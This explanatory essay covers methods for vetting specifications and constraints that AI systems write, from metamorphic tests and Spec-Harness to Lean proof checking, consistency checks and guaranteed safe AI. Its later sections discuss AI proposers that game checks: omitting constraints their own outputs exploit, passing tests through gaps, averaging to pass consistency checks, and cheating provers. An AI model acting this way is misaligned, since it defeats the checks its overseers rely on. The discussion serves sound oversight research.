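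Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, prove several results of this type. An *optimization model* describes a decision as something to minimise or maximise, such as cost, within limits such as a budget. Language models can write one from a description in English, and ordinary software then finds the best plan. To test the optimization model without knowing the right plan, Li and Hai change numbers in the description, solve the problem again and compare the results. For example, a larger budget must never lead to a worse plan. They prove that their tests are sound as long as the tester has correctly identified what each number stands for.

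Suppose a company has to deliver 60 boxes as cheaply as possible. A van carries 10 boxes and costs £30, and a lorry carries 20 and costs £50. The best plan is three lorries for £150. A faulty model sets the lorry's price at £500, so its cheapest plan is six vans for £180.

| Change | What must happen to the lowest cost | Correct model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the lorry's price to £55 | It must not fall | £150 → £165 | £180 → £180 |
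| Make lorries extremely expensive | It must equal the cost without lorries | £180 | £180 |
| Deliver no boxes | It must be zero | £0 | £0 |
| Swap all the figures for vans and lorries | It must stay the same | £150 → £150 | £180 → £150 |

The faulty model passes the first three tests because it is a correct model of a different problem, in which a lorry costs £500. Li and Hai prove that a model with this kind of error passes every test in their set that changes one number at a time. Only the last test exposes the error, and that test works only if the two vehicles have the same role in the problem.

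Their tests all miss two other changes. If a model multiplies *every* cost by ten, all comparisons between costs stay the same. This is harmless if the company only wants the cheapest plan. (The doubled distances would also leave the shortest route unchanged, but they would be wrong for anyone who wants to know the distance.) The tests also can't detect an unnecessary limit that doesn't matter in any test case. A made-up rule that the company may use at most 500 vans makes no difference when it has 60 boxes to deliver, but might matter if the business grew.

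Li and Hai then inserted errors into 326 correct models to see whether the predictions held. They ran the tests once with an independent statement of the model's structure, including its limits, and once without it:

| Error | Caught with the independent statement | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| A limit reversed, such as "at least" for "at most" | 73.3% | 49.6% |
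| A limit left out | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Everything to be minimised or maximised doubled | 0% | 0% |
| An unnecessary limit added | 0% | 0% |

The tests raised no false alarms on the correct models in either version.

The third row matters most for vetting. A tester can find a missing limit by reducing a resource to zero and checking that the task becomes impossible. If the company has no vehicles, it can't deliver any boxes, so a model that still finds a plan must lack the limit on vehicles. But the tester has to know that the limit should exist. Without an independent statement of the limits, the tester can only take them from the model, so any limit the model leaves out is also missing from the tests.

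An earlier method uses a threshold, so it doesn't need that knowledge. It raises an alarm if an extreme change to a resource changes the result by less than 5%, because the model may have ignored the resource. In Li and Hai's version, this method flagged 87% of the models with a missing limit, but also 55% of the correct ones. A correct model's result may barely change if the company has plenty of that resource. Li and Hai prove that no threshold removes these false alarms without making the test useless.

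These proofs apply to one set of tests for one type of mathematical model. Tests for other tasks will have different blind spots, and often nobody will have identified them. It therefore helps to include different kinds of constraint, since ten relations of the same kind may all miss the same error.

### When a partial set is enough

An incomplete set of constraints can still be useful. According to Lahiri, Endres and colleagues' postconditions caught one in eight Defects4J bugs, including some that Daikon's invariants had missed. With the independent statement, Li and Hai's tests caught 56% of the basic errors in optimization models, compared with about 29% without it.

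Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the constraints reject no correct answers:

| Errors caught | Wrong answers that pass | Wrong share of the answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One in eight | about 88 | 8.9% |
| 29% | 71 | 7.3% |
| 56% | 44 | 4.7% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |

Catching more than half of the errors with almost no effort is worthwhile if the alternative is to check nothing. It does less to justify trusting the answers that pass, since nearly one in twenty is still wrong. The first row hardly improves on the original 10%.

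Li and Hai also estimated when such tests are worth using, by applying them to models that the language model Qwen2.5-7B had written for four public benchmarks. In a separate pass, the same language model identified what each number in the description stood for. The tests flagged 1,094 models, but 316 of those gave the right answer. Li and Hai went through such false alarms on one benchmark and found that most arose because the language model had misidentified a number. Overall, a person would have to review about 1.4 flagged models for each wrong answer found. Compared with no checking, the tests are worth using if a wrong model costs more than 1.4 reviews, as one bad plan easily could for a delivery company.

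Other checks can cover some of the gaps. In a smaller comparison, Li and Hai had DeepSeek-V4-flash judge 132 faulty and 60 correct models, with five votes on each. It flagged 93% of the faulty models but also 12% of the correct ones. Excluding the two kinds of error that the tests can't detect, the judge and the tests together caught 106 of 108 faulty models, only one of which the judge had missed. The tests' main advantage was that each alarm came with proof of a conflict between the model and the stated meaning of the numbers, so a reviewer could deal with those alarms first.

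A partial set can also be enough if it covers the error that would do the most harm. A head teacher who mainly worries about double-booked teachers can rely on the constraint against double-booking, even if the timetable has other faults. She would need a more complete set to publish the timetable without anyone checking it.

The figures above come from errors that existed before anyone applied the constraints. They may be too optimistic if a model writes its answer to satisfy those constraints, or revises it until it passes. For the ladder problem, returning 0 is the simplest way to satisfy "the result isn't negative". The easiest way for a model to pass can therefore be through a gap that a careless programmer would seldom run into.

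## How can missing constraints be found?

One way to find missing constraints is to write some wrong answers on purpose and see which ones pass, ideally before anyone relies on the constraints. A person who sees a wrong answer pass can ask which unstated rule it breaks. That is probably easier than reading a list of rules and asking what is missing.

### Scoring constraints on altered answers

Nobody can try a constraint on every possible input and output, but a test can estimate how sound and how complete it is. Let T be a collection of inputs with their correct outputs, and let M contain the same inputs with outputs that a tool has altered. For a constraint C, or several constraints taken together:

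- soundness on T = (pairs in T that C accepts) / (all pairs in T)
- completeness on M = (pairs in M that C rejects) / (all pairs in M)

C is sound on T if it accepts every pair in T.

Suppose a program must return the larger of two numbers. For 3 and 7, the correct output is 7. Changing that output by 1 or 2 in either direction, or replacing it with 0, gives five mutants.

| Output for 3 and 7 | "At least as large as both numbers" | "One of the two numbers" |
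|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | accepted | accepted |
| 8 | accepted | rejected |
| 6 | rejected | rejected |
| 9 | accepted | rejected |
| 5 | rejected | rejected |
| 0 | rejected | rejected |
| Completeness | 3/5 = 60% | 5/5 = 100% |

Both constraints are sound. The mutants that satisfy "at least as large as both numbers" are 8 and 9, and anyone who asks what is wrong with them will soon find the missing rule, that the result must be one of the two numbers.

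The perfect score of "one of the two numbers" is misleading. A program that always returned the *smaller* number would satisfy this constraint, but its output in the first test, 3, isn't among the five mutants. A second test with the numbers 6 and 7 produces the same mutants, and the constraint accepts 6, so its score over both tests drops to 9/10. The two constraints together reject all ten mutants, and they are in fact complete.

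A tester needs both the soundness and completeness scores, because a constraint that rejects everything is 100% complete but 0% sound, and one that accepts everything is 100% sound but 0% complete. The completeness score assumes that every altered output is wrong. This is true for a program that returns the larger of two numbers. But if a program may return the common elements of two arrays in any order, a good specification gets a lower completeness score for accepting a reordered list.

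### Spec-Harness

A low score doesn't show whether the precondition or the postcondition is at fault. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java function that switches the case of letters and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a postcondition that only requires a lowercase letter to become *some* capital letter, so "b" could become "Q". For a capital letter, it allows any result. The model's precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. The verifier accepted this specification. Repairing it would require a stricter postcondition and a more lenient precondition.

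Spec-Harness therefore calculates four scores:

| Score | Tested on | A low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | Correct outputs | The postcondition is wrong |
| Postcondition completeness | Up to five altered versions of each output | The postcondition is too weak |
| Precondition correctness | Inputs that the program handles | The precondition is too strict |
| Precondition completeness | Inputs on which the program fails | The precondition is too weak |

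The tool tests each input x and output y against P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y), where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition, because a postcondition applies only to inputs that the precondition allows. A mutant counts as rejected only if P allows its input and Q forbids its output. A precondition that excludes valid inputs therefore also lowers the postcondition's completeness.

For each test, Spec-Harness replaces the function body with one fixed input and output. The verifier then tries to prove that the specification accepts this case and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the tool leaves the case out. This avoids an ambiguity in many of the verification rates reported so far, where a failed proof could mean either a bad specification or a weak prover.

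Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 specifications that had passed a verifier. Of these, 65.2% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs, 40.1% rejected at least three quarters of the altered outputs, and 35.6% did both. About a quarter scored zero automatically because they had no postcondition or the model had changed the program.

Houdini, which keeps every guess that the checker can't refute, had the highest verification rate, 94% on one of the two benchmarks, but its specifications met both thresholds on only 2% of those tasks. The checker never refuted a precondition, presumably because no other code called these functions, so Houdini kept contradictory guesses. In 91% of its verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the program satisfied the specification trivially.

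The scores can also help a model add constraints it missed. Misu and colleagues gave three coding agents a verifier and, in half of the runs, Spec-Harness too. They scored the results on tests the agents had never seen. With Spec-Harness, the share of tasks that met both thresholds rose for every agent on both benchmarks, by 3 to 16 percentage points. Three of the six increases were statistically significant. The largest increase was for OpenAI's Codex, from 25% to 41%. However, Claude Code's verification rate on the same benchmark fell from 68% to 45%, partly because stricter postconditions are harder to prove.

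The scores are still a rough guide to any single specification. When two doctoral students judged 100 specifications without seeing the scores, their verdict matched Spec-Harness's on 67. The tool also takes its "correct" outputs from an existing program, so if that program has a bug, a specification scores higher for matching the wrong output. People without a trusted program would have to supply some correct outputs themselves. They may not need many, since Spec-Harness used only five per task, but Misu and colleagues chose those five from at least 100 to run as much of the program's code as possible.

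### Testing specifications that people wrote

Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, turn property-based testing on the specification itself. Their starting point is a test case with an input x and its intended output ŷ, and they make three checks:

- The precondition accepts x.
- The postcondition accepts ŷ.
- The postcondition accepts no other output for x.

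The last check covers infinitely many outputs, so the tool can only look for a counterexample. It first tries random outputs, then variants of ŷ made by flipping true to false, shifting a number slightly, or changing, removing or adding one element of a list.

Small changes to a correct output find errors that random outputs would almost never reveal. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Feng, 2026), a post about the same work, describes a task that converts a number to binary and puts "db" at both ends, so that 0 becomes "db0db". A random string is very unlikely to begin and end with "db", but changing one character of the correct answer gives "db/db", which the published specification wrongly accepts. The specification turns each character into a digit by subtracting the character code of "0", and the language Lean replaces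 negative results of such subtractions with 0. The code for the slash is one less than the code for "0", so the slash counts as a zero.

Another published specification is for a program that finds the last position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number is absent. It sets conditions for a result of −1 and for results of zero or more, but none for results below −1. Changing a result of −1 slightly, to −2, shows the problem, because a program that always returned −2 would satisfy the specification. Requiring the result to lie between −1 and the list's last position fixes this.

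Both specifications come from VERINA and CLEVER, benchmarks that people had written and checked. Feng and colleagues report defects in about 10% of their specifications. In the post, Feng reports 31 flagged specifications among 292 tested, while the paper lists 34 problems among all 350 specifications, including three that the researchers found with an AI prover. Of the 34, 28 were specifications that were too weak, one was a bug in a program, and the other five were specifications that were wrong or possibly wrong in some other way. Testing found 13 of the defects in VERINA in nine minutes, while the AI prover took about eight hours to check the same benchmark.

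These tests are better at finding constraints that are too weak than ones that are too strict. A tool can generate any number of wrong answers from one correct answer, but not the unusual correct answers that an overly strict constraint would reject. When Feng and colleagues had a language model write specifications for VERINA, seven faulty ones passed a review by another model. Property-based testing caught two. The other five were all too strict, and for at least three of them the test cases happened to meet the extra requirements.

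The tests also missed many faults in CLEVER. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had AI agents write their own specification from each English description and try to prove it equivalent to the published one. If the two were not equivalent, the agent had to argue either that a particular one was wrong or that both were defensible readings. This audit found errors in 80 of the 161 published specifications, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. They may have accepted some too readily, since each came with an argument in its favour. Even so, property-based testing had flagged only 18 entries, one of them for the bug in the program. According to Feng's post, it could test only 104 of the specifications. If faults are as common among those as in the whole set, it found about a third of the faulty ones.

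For another 13 problems, the agents' specification and the published one differed, but both fitted the description. The user has to settle such a disagreement, much as with the inputs that TiCoder picks because candidate programs disagree on them.

### AuxSpec: two versions of one specification

A proof that two specifications are equivalent is informative only to the extent that they were written independently. The agents in the CLEVER audit worked from the English text without seeing the published specification, so they had a chance of noticing any constraints it left out. *AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also compares two specifications of the same problem, but a language model writes one from the other.

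A clear specification often can't run as a program, so it needs a separate executable version. For example, a specification of the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers could require that the result divides both numbers and that no larger number does. Checking this literally would mean testing infinitely many larger numbers, so the executable version tests only those up to the smaller input. The *equivalence theorem* states that both versions accept the same outputs for every valid input. If the executable version stopped too early, say at half the smaller input, then for 4 and 4 it would accept 2 as well as 4, and trying to prove the theorem would expose the mistake. But if the problem had asked for the greatest common *prime* divisor and both versions left out "prime", the proof would still succeed because the two versions would agree.

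Wang and colleagues used language models to write two specifications for each of 3,037 programming problems, one that can run and one that can't. All the problems had passed tests and a review by AI judges before anyone tried to prove the two specifications equivalent. The proof attempts exposed errors in 31 problems, or 1%. In 19 of these, the error was in the specification that can't run, which the tests had not covered.

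One of the researchers then reviewed 300 of the problems by hand, without help from a model. The reviewer compared each specification and its reference program with the problem description, and recorded an error only if a test case demonstrated it. The review found 21 faulty problems, and the attempt to prove the reference programs correct revealed one more, for a total of 22 (7.3%). These contained 23 errors: ten in postconditions, ten in programs and three in preconditions.

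A separate count covers only errors in the specifications of these 300 problems, and includes those that the equivalence proofs had exposed:

| How the error came to light | Errors |
|---|---|
| Review only | 9 |
| Review and attempted proof | 3 |
| Attempted proof only | 2 |

In the nine cases that only the review caught, the equivalence theorem had already been proved. Both versions shared the same misunderstanding of the problem, so further proving would not have revealed it.

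One of the two errors that the reviewer missed came from a formula of the form "i < n → A ↔ B", which had to hold for every i. A reader would naturally read it as saying that A and B are equivalent whenever i is less than n. Lean groups it as "(i < n → A) ↔ B", and the resulting postcondition rejected every output. The other error involved distances calculated with rounded decimal numbers, about which Lean can prove very little.

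Two reviewers also checked 100 specifications from models that Wang and colleagues had trained on this material. All 100 had passed the automatic tests and judges, but ten were wrong. Each of the ten omitted an input limit that the problem description stated, such as a range of permitted values. Random tests missed these omissions because random inputs seldom come close to such limits.

### Estimating how many errors remain

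Review and proof found few of the same errors, which suggests that both may have missed others. The number missed can be estimated with *capture-recapture*, a method that biologists use to count animals and software engineers have applied to faults found in code inspections.

Suppose a biologist catches 12 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 5 fish, and 3 of them have marks. If the second catch is typical of the pond, three fifths of all the fish have marks. Since she marked 12, there should be 20 fish. In general, if the catches contain a and b animals and c animals appear in both, the estimate is

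N = ab / c.

For AuxSpec, the review found 12 errors in the specifications and the attempted proofs found 5, including 3 that the review also found. The estimated total is 12 × 5 / 3 = 20 errors. Together, the two methods found 14 distinct errors, so about six would remain.

With so few errors, this estimate is very rough. An overlap of two would have raised it to 30, and an overlap of four would have lowered it to 15. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 18.5, with a margin of error of about 8, so anywhere from zero to about 13 errors could remain undiscovered.

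A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two methods are independent, meaning that an error caught in review is as likely as any other to turn up in a proof attempt. This is clearly false for AuxSpec, because an equivalence proof can't catch a misunderstanding that both versions share. If two methods tend to catch different errors, they overlap less than independent methods would, and the estimate comes out too high.

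Two similar reviewers usually make the estimate too low, because both find the easy gaps and miss the hard ones. Suppose a set of constraints has 40 gaps, and each reviewer notices 90% of the 20 obvious ones and 10% of the 20 obscure ones. Each then finds about 20 gaps, with about 16.4 in common. The estimate is 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24. Together the reviewers have found almost that many, so they appear to have nearly finished even though about 16 gaps remain.

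In Zietsman's experiment with obscure professional conventions, an extreme case, Claude and Codex found the same three errors. The estimated total is therefore 3 × 3 / 3 = 3, which would leave none to find, but there were five errors and both tools had missed the same two.

A supervisor could use the method by asking two proposers to list constraints without seeing each other's lists. Suppose one writes 12 sound constraints, the other writes 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30, of which 18 are known. Such a small overlap between similar proposers is a good reason to keep looking. If 9 constraints were on both lists, the estimated total would be 13.3, of which 13 would be known. That would be reassuring if the proposers were an accountant and an engineer, but much less so if they were two language models with similar training.

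### Attribute exploration

Capture-recapture estimates how many constraints are missing but doesn't identify them. In *attribute exploration*, an expert answers a series of questions until no constraints are missing for a given list of properties. Bernhard Ganter developed the method in the 1980s as part of *formal concept analysis*, a branch of mathematics that studies tables of objects and their attributes.

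The expert first chooses the attributes. The software then proposes *implications*, which are statements of the form "everything with these attributes also has those". The expert either confirms each implication or gives a counterexample, which goes into a table of examples. The software only proposes implications that agree with every example so far and don't follow from implications the expert has confirmed.

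To choose a question about a set of attributes A, the software finds all the examples that have every attribute in A and collects all the attributes those examples share. This set is written A″. If A″ contains any attribute that isn't in A, the software asks whether A → A″ is always true.

Sorting, for example, can be described with five attributes: the output is in order, has the same length as the input, has the same distinct values, is a rearrangement of the input, and is correct. Including "correct" as an attribute lets the exploration cover both soundness and completeness. The table starts with one example that has all five attributes, the correct output [1, 2, 2] for the input [2, 1, 2]. The expert's counterexamples are other outputs for the same input.

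| Question | Expert's reply |
|---|---|
| Does every output have all five attributes? | No: [7, 1] has none |
| Does every correct output have the other four? | Yes |
| Does every rearrangement have the other four? | No: [2, 1, 2] is out of order |
| Does every rearrangement have the same length and distinct values? | Yes |
| If the distinct values are the same, is it a rearrangement of the same length? | No: [1, 2] |
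| If the length is the same, is it a rearrangement with the same distinct values? | No: [7, 7, 7] |
| If both are the same, is it a rearrangement? | No: [1, 1, 2] |
| Is every rearrangement that is in order correct? | Yes |

The exploration then stops. The expert's first "yes" confirms that the other four attributes are sound constraints, and the last "yes" confirms that "in order" and "a rearrangement" are together complete.

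If all the expert's replies were right, every other true implication between the five attributes follows from the confirmed ones. This is because the software stops only when every set of attributes that respects the confirmed implications is exactly what some group of examples has in common. So if an implication doesn't follow from the confirmed ones, at least one example in the table contradicts it. For instance, [7, 7, 7] shows that "in order and the same length" doesn't imply "correct".

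That condition is hard to meet because each question is about all possible cases. People in the experiments with robot games often approved specifications because they hadn't thought of a losing plan. A wrong "yes" is especially harmful because the software then accepts the implication as true and skips every question that the implication seems to answer. The number of questions can also grow very quickly as the expert adds attributes.

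Suppose the expert had left "a rearrangement" off the list. The software would eventually ask whether an output must be correct if it is in order and has the same length and the same distinct values as the input. An expert who thought of [1, 1, 2] would answer no. The exploration would end without finding any combination of attributes that guarantees a correct answer, which would show that the list needs another attribute. But an expert who answered yes would end up with the same mistake as Venter's specification, and the software would report the set as complete.

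A tool that made small changes to correct outputs could have shown the expert the counterexample before she replied, since subtracting 1 from the middle element of [1, 2, 2] gives [1, 1, 2].

### A concept that nobody has thought of

Suppose a haulage company vets constraints for a route planner, and everyone involved has cars in mind. The shortest route to a customer passes under a bridge too low for a lorry. The company lists this route among the correct answers because it is the shortest. A tool that alters the route may produce one that avoids the bridge, but it will count that route as wrong because it is longer, and the constraints will score well for rejecting it.

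A second specification by someone who also has cars in mind will agree with the first, and a proof that they are equivalent will succeed. Two reviewers who don't consider vehicle height will both overlook the rule, and capture-recapture can't count an error that neither had any chance of finding. In an attribute exploration, the expert will confirm that the shortest route along existing roads is always correct, because the list of attributes doesn't include height. The idea that height matters has to come from outside these methods, perhaps from a road sign or a driver who has had to turn back.

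## Does vetting still work when the proposer is more capable than the reviewer?

Suppose a hospital has an AI system plan the doses for patients who take several drugs. The system also proposes constraints that every plan must satisfy, and a doctor vets them. One constraint limits a quantity she has never heard of, so she can't tell whether the limit is right. The others are clear and correct, but none covers a dangerous interaction between two new drugs. She doesn't know about the interaction, so she doesn't notice the omission.

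The system may have missed it too. But if its training rewarded plans that passed the checks, it may have learned, without any intent to deceive, to propose constraints that its own plans easily satisfy.

The doctor therefore faces three difficulties. She can't follow one constraint, she can't see that another is missing, and the proposer gains from that gap. An explanation of the unfamiliar quantity might help her judge the first constraint, but it wouldn't reveal the missing one. A pharmacologist might notice the gap. If the proposer gains from gaps, the doctor also has to expect them wherever they are most useful to the proposer.

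### A proof too long to read

Mathematics is now the clearest case of people vetting the work of a system that can do things they can't. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose software can check proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that it is too long for any human to check. Alpöge said he was presenting it before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

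A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their confidence:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
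- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the first of these requires mathematical judgement. Nobody had to follow the proof, and the statement is short enough for an expert to read carefully. The communities could vet the work of a far more capable prover because they only had to know what the hypothesis says.

They also had two advantages that the doctor lacks. People had written the statement before the proof existed, so the prover had no influence over it. And mathematicians had studied the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so they knew very well how to state it correctly.

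*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection that gives other problems the first of these advantages. The collection contains 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. It already included the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials, when AI-assisted work produced a counterexample in 2026. A formal proof using the collection's statement of the conjecture confirmed the result.

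### Proofs of the wrong statement

A Lean proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. If the statement doesn't match the intended problem, mathematicians call it a *misformalization*. Every contribution to the collection has to pass a review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Even so, contributors have had to correct 291 misformalizations:

| What went wrong | Number corrected |
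|---|---|
| The statement misrepresents the text, for example by leaving out a condition | 140 (48%) |
| The statement overlooks how Lean defines something | 103 (35%) |
| The statement overlooks how Lean reads the notation, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 (3%) |
| The text relies on an unstated convention | 23 (8%) |
| The text misreports the original problem | 15 (5%) |
| The original problem contains a mathematical error | 1 (0.3%) |

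One definition was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required an odd coefficient for *every* power of x. In Lean, the polynomial x² + x + 1 also has coefficients for x³, x⁴ and so on, all of them zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition. A reader who knows what a polynomial is, but not how Lean represents one, would probably approve it.

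*Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements from an early release, 14 of which didn't match their sources. Seven were slightly different problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. The weaker statements are the dangerous ones, because a prover can get credit for a problem it hasn't solved. The paper calls the 14% a lower bound. The sample consisted of solved problems and simpler supporting statements, so the rate for open problems could be different. The 14% also isn't the reviewers' error rate, because the audit doesn't count the wrong statements they had rejected.

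Erdős problem 728, one of the questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, shows how a missing condition can make a hard problem trivial. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! (4!, for example, means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The sum a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of the logarithm of n, and a and b must each be larger than a given multiple of n.

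The published problem gave no upper limit on a + b, so the first formal version didn't either. This lets a solver choose n = 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the required margin of a + b over n falls to zero. With a = 2 and b = 3, for example, 2! × 3! is 12, which divides 1! × 4!, or 24. Any larger pair of consecutive numbers also works, so the solver can meet the other condition by choosing a large pair. The corrected version also requires a + b to exceed n by less than a slightly larger multiple of the logarithm, which rules out n = 1.

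Software could not determine which version of Erdős Problem #728 Erdős had meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the wording on the Erdős problems website was vague and the intended meaning unclear when Kevin Barreto announced a proof by the AI system Aristotle on 4 January 2026. Aristotle produced a further proof two days later, and people accepted the problem as solved after some discussion.

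Even when a statement has only one formal meaning, people may disagree about what its proof achieves. *Formal Conjectures* credits the system AlphaProof Nexus with resolving nine Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count nine statements from seven problems, only four of which they consider unambiguously resolved. Bloom runs the Erdős problems website, so he is unusually well placed to judge. For problem 741, the result depends on what "density" means. The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. A reviewer who saw only "proved" or "disproved" would learn very little about this problem.

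A more capable prover can also help the reviewers. The collection's maintainers run AlphaProof on new submissions and regularly have it try to prove or disprove existing statements. When they inspect its results, they mostly find misformalizations. For example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft of problem 918 because the draft used "exactly" where one of Erdős's papers had "at most". If a system suddenly solves a problem that has resisted experts for decades, the statement is worth rechecking. This method can catch mistakes that make a problem easy, but it is much less likely to expose a wrong statement that is as hard as the right one, as half of the wrong statements in the audit were.

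### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results from about 4,000 attempted problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, and that many of the proofs come with Lean versions.

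Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that about half of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a tool in which one AI agent looks for errors in a proof and another checks its objections, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu helped develop OSVerify, and 11 preprints don't establish how common mistakes are among all 722. Still, the results show why a reviewer can't assume the model has checked its own work.

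When a manuscript has a Lean proof, people still have to vet what it proves. That is much less to read, but it may be harder to vet than the Riemann hypothesis was. Besides the main theorem, a family of results can include companion results and consequences, and there may be no earlier, independently written statement to compare these with. The model then both proposes the specification and writes the answer.

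An older statement doesn't settle every dispute either. In September, OpenAI released a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI took the formal statement from the collection, changing only technical details such as notation, and that the result establishes two of the four alternatives in the official description of a million-dollar prize problem. Liu points out that the result doesn't cover a fluid without an outside force, and that other researchers dispute whether the formal statement captures the informal one. The proof checker can't settle that dispute, which is about what people wanted to know about fluids.

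### Consistency checks for chess and forecasts

For most tasks, no machine can check the whole answer, and people know only some of the constraints a correct answer must meet. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how people could test a model that outperforms them. They applied the idea behind metamorphic testing, using relations that people can state and understand.

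The best chess engines play far better than any human, so a person can't reliably tell whether an engine has assessed a difficult position correctly. But if neither side can still castle, mirroring the board left to right doesn't change who is winning, so the engine should give both positions the same assessment. Fluri and colleagues found pairs of equivalent positions that an engine assessed in opposite ways. At least one assessment in each pair had to be wrong, although a human might not know which.

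They did the same with forecasts. The world record for the 100 metres can only get faster, so a forecast for 2030 shouldn't be slower than one for 2028. But GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would move back and forth over time. These forecasts were hard to check because the outcomes weren't known yet, not because the model was better than people.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measured how serious such contradictions are by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. Someone could sell it a 60p bet on each candidate that pays £1 if that candidate wins. The seller would receive £1.20 and pay out at most £1, making at least 20p whatever the result. They found that consistency correlated with accuracy once the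 outcomes were known, so it can give an early indication of which forecasters are better.

People write these relations, so they don't have to follow a constraint that only the model understands. But the relations can still leave gaps. A forecaster that gives both candidates in every two-person race a 50% chance is consistent but useless. A model can also learn to pass the checks without getting better at the task. For example, a chess engine could average its assessments of a position and its mirror image, and report that average for both. It would always pass the mirror test, even if both assessments were wrong. The correlation that Paleka and colleagues found might therefore weaken if developers trained models to be consistent.

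### Guaranteed safe AI

Consistency checks look for mistakes after a model has answered. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed something more ambitious in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*: to require a proof that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. Their framework has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
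- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

For the hospital, the world model would predict how a patient's body responds to each combination of doses. The specification might cap the chance of any drug reaching a toxic level at one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that the AI system's plans meet this limit. As with the Riemann hypothesis, the doctor wouldn't need to understand the proof or how the system found the plan, so she could concentrate on the specification.

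Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, a proof about a drug plan depends on a world model and applies only to the patients that model describes. If the model leaves out an interaction between two new drugs, the plan can still poison someone even though the proof is valid. The doctor would have to vet the world model as well as the specification, and the model may be far larger.

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of things like human biology that are complete and accurate enough to turn proofs into strong guarantees about the physical world. He also doubts that AI will soon remove this obstacle. Supporters of such guarantees can reply that a world model can allow for a wide range of possible responses instead of predicting everything, and that a guarantee covering the whole range is still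 useful. This reply seems more convincing for an insulin pump, which does one thing, than for an AI system that can send emails, write code and hire people. Even for the pump, someone has to decide how wide the range should be.

Engineers have used parts of the proposal for decades to verify small, well-defined systems. Extending it to highly capable, general AI systems is still a proposed research programme. If an AI system also drafts the specification and the world model, people would need to vet both, and the AI could have left something out of either.

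### A proposer that gains from an omission

Several methods for estimating what a set of constraints misses become unreliable if the omissions are deliberate. Suppose answers can contain 50 kinds of error, and the proposed constraints catch 49 of them. A test with equal numbers of mutants of each kind would give a completeness score of 98%, which is an average over the errors the tester thought of. But if the proposer's own wrong answers contain only the 50th kind, the constraints won't catch any of them.

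A second proposer also helps less when omissions are deliberate. In the earlier example, adding an independent proposer cut the 20% chance that a given constraint was missing to 4%. If the first proposer always leaves that constraint out on purpose, the chance is 20% again, even if the second gains nothing from leaving it out. If both gain from leaving it out, the second may not help at all.

Developers of proof-checking software already prepare for provers that cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator, a tool designed for submitters who may be trying to fool it. A dishonest submitter might prove a theorem that only resembles the problem, make the statement trivially true by redefining a word in it, or assume the result. Comparator keeps its own copy of the statement and everything the statement depends on, and rejects any submission that doesn't match. It also rejects proofs that rely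 on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, so a submitter can't just assume the result.

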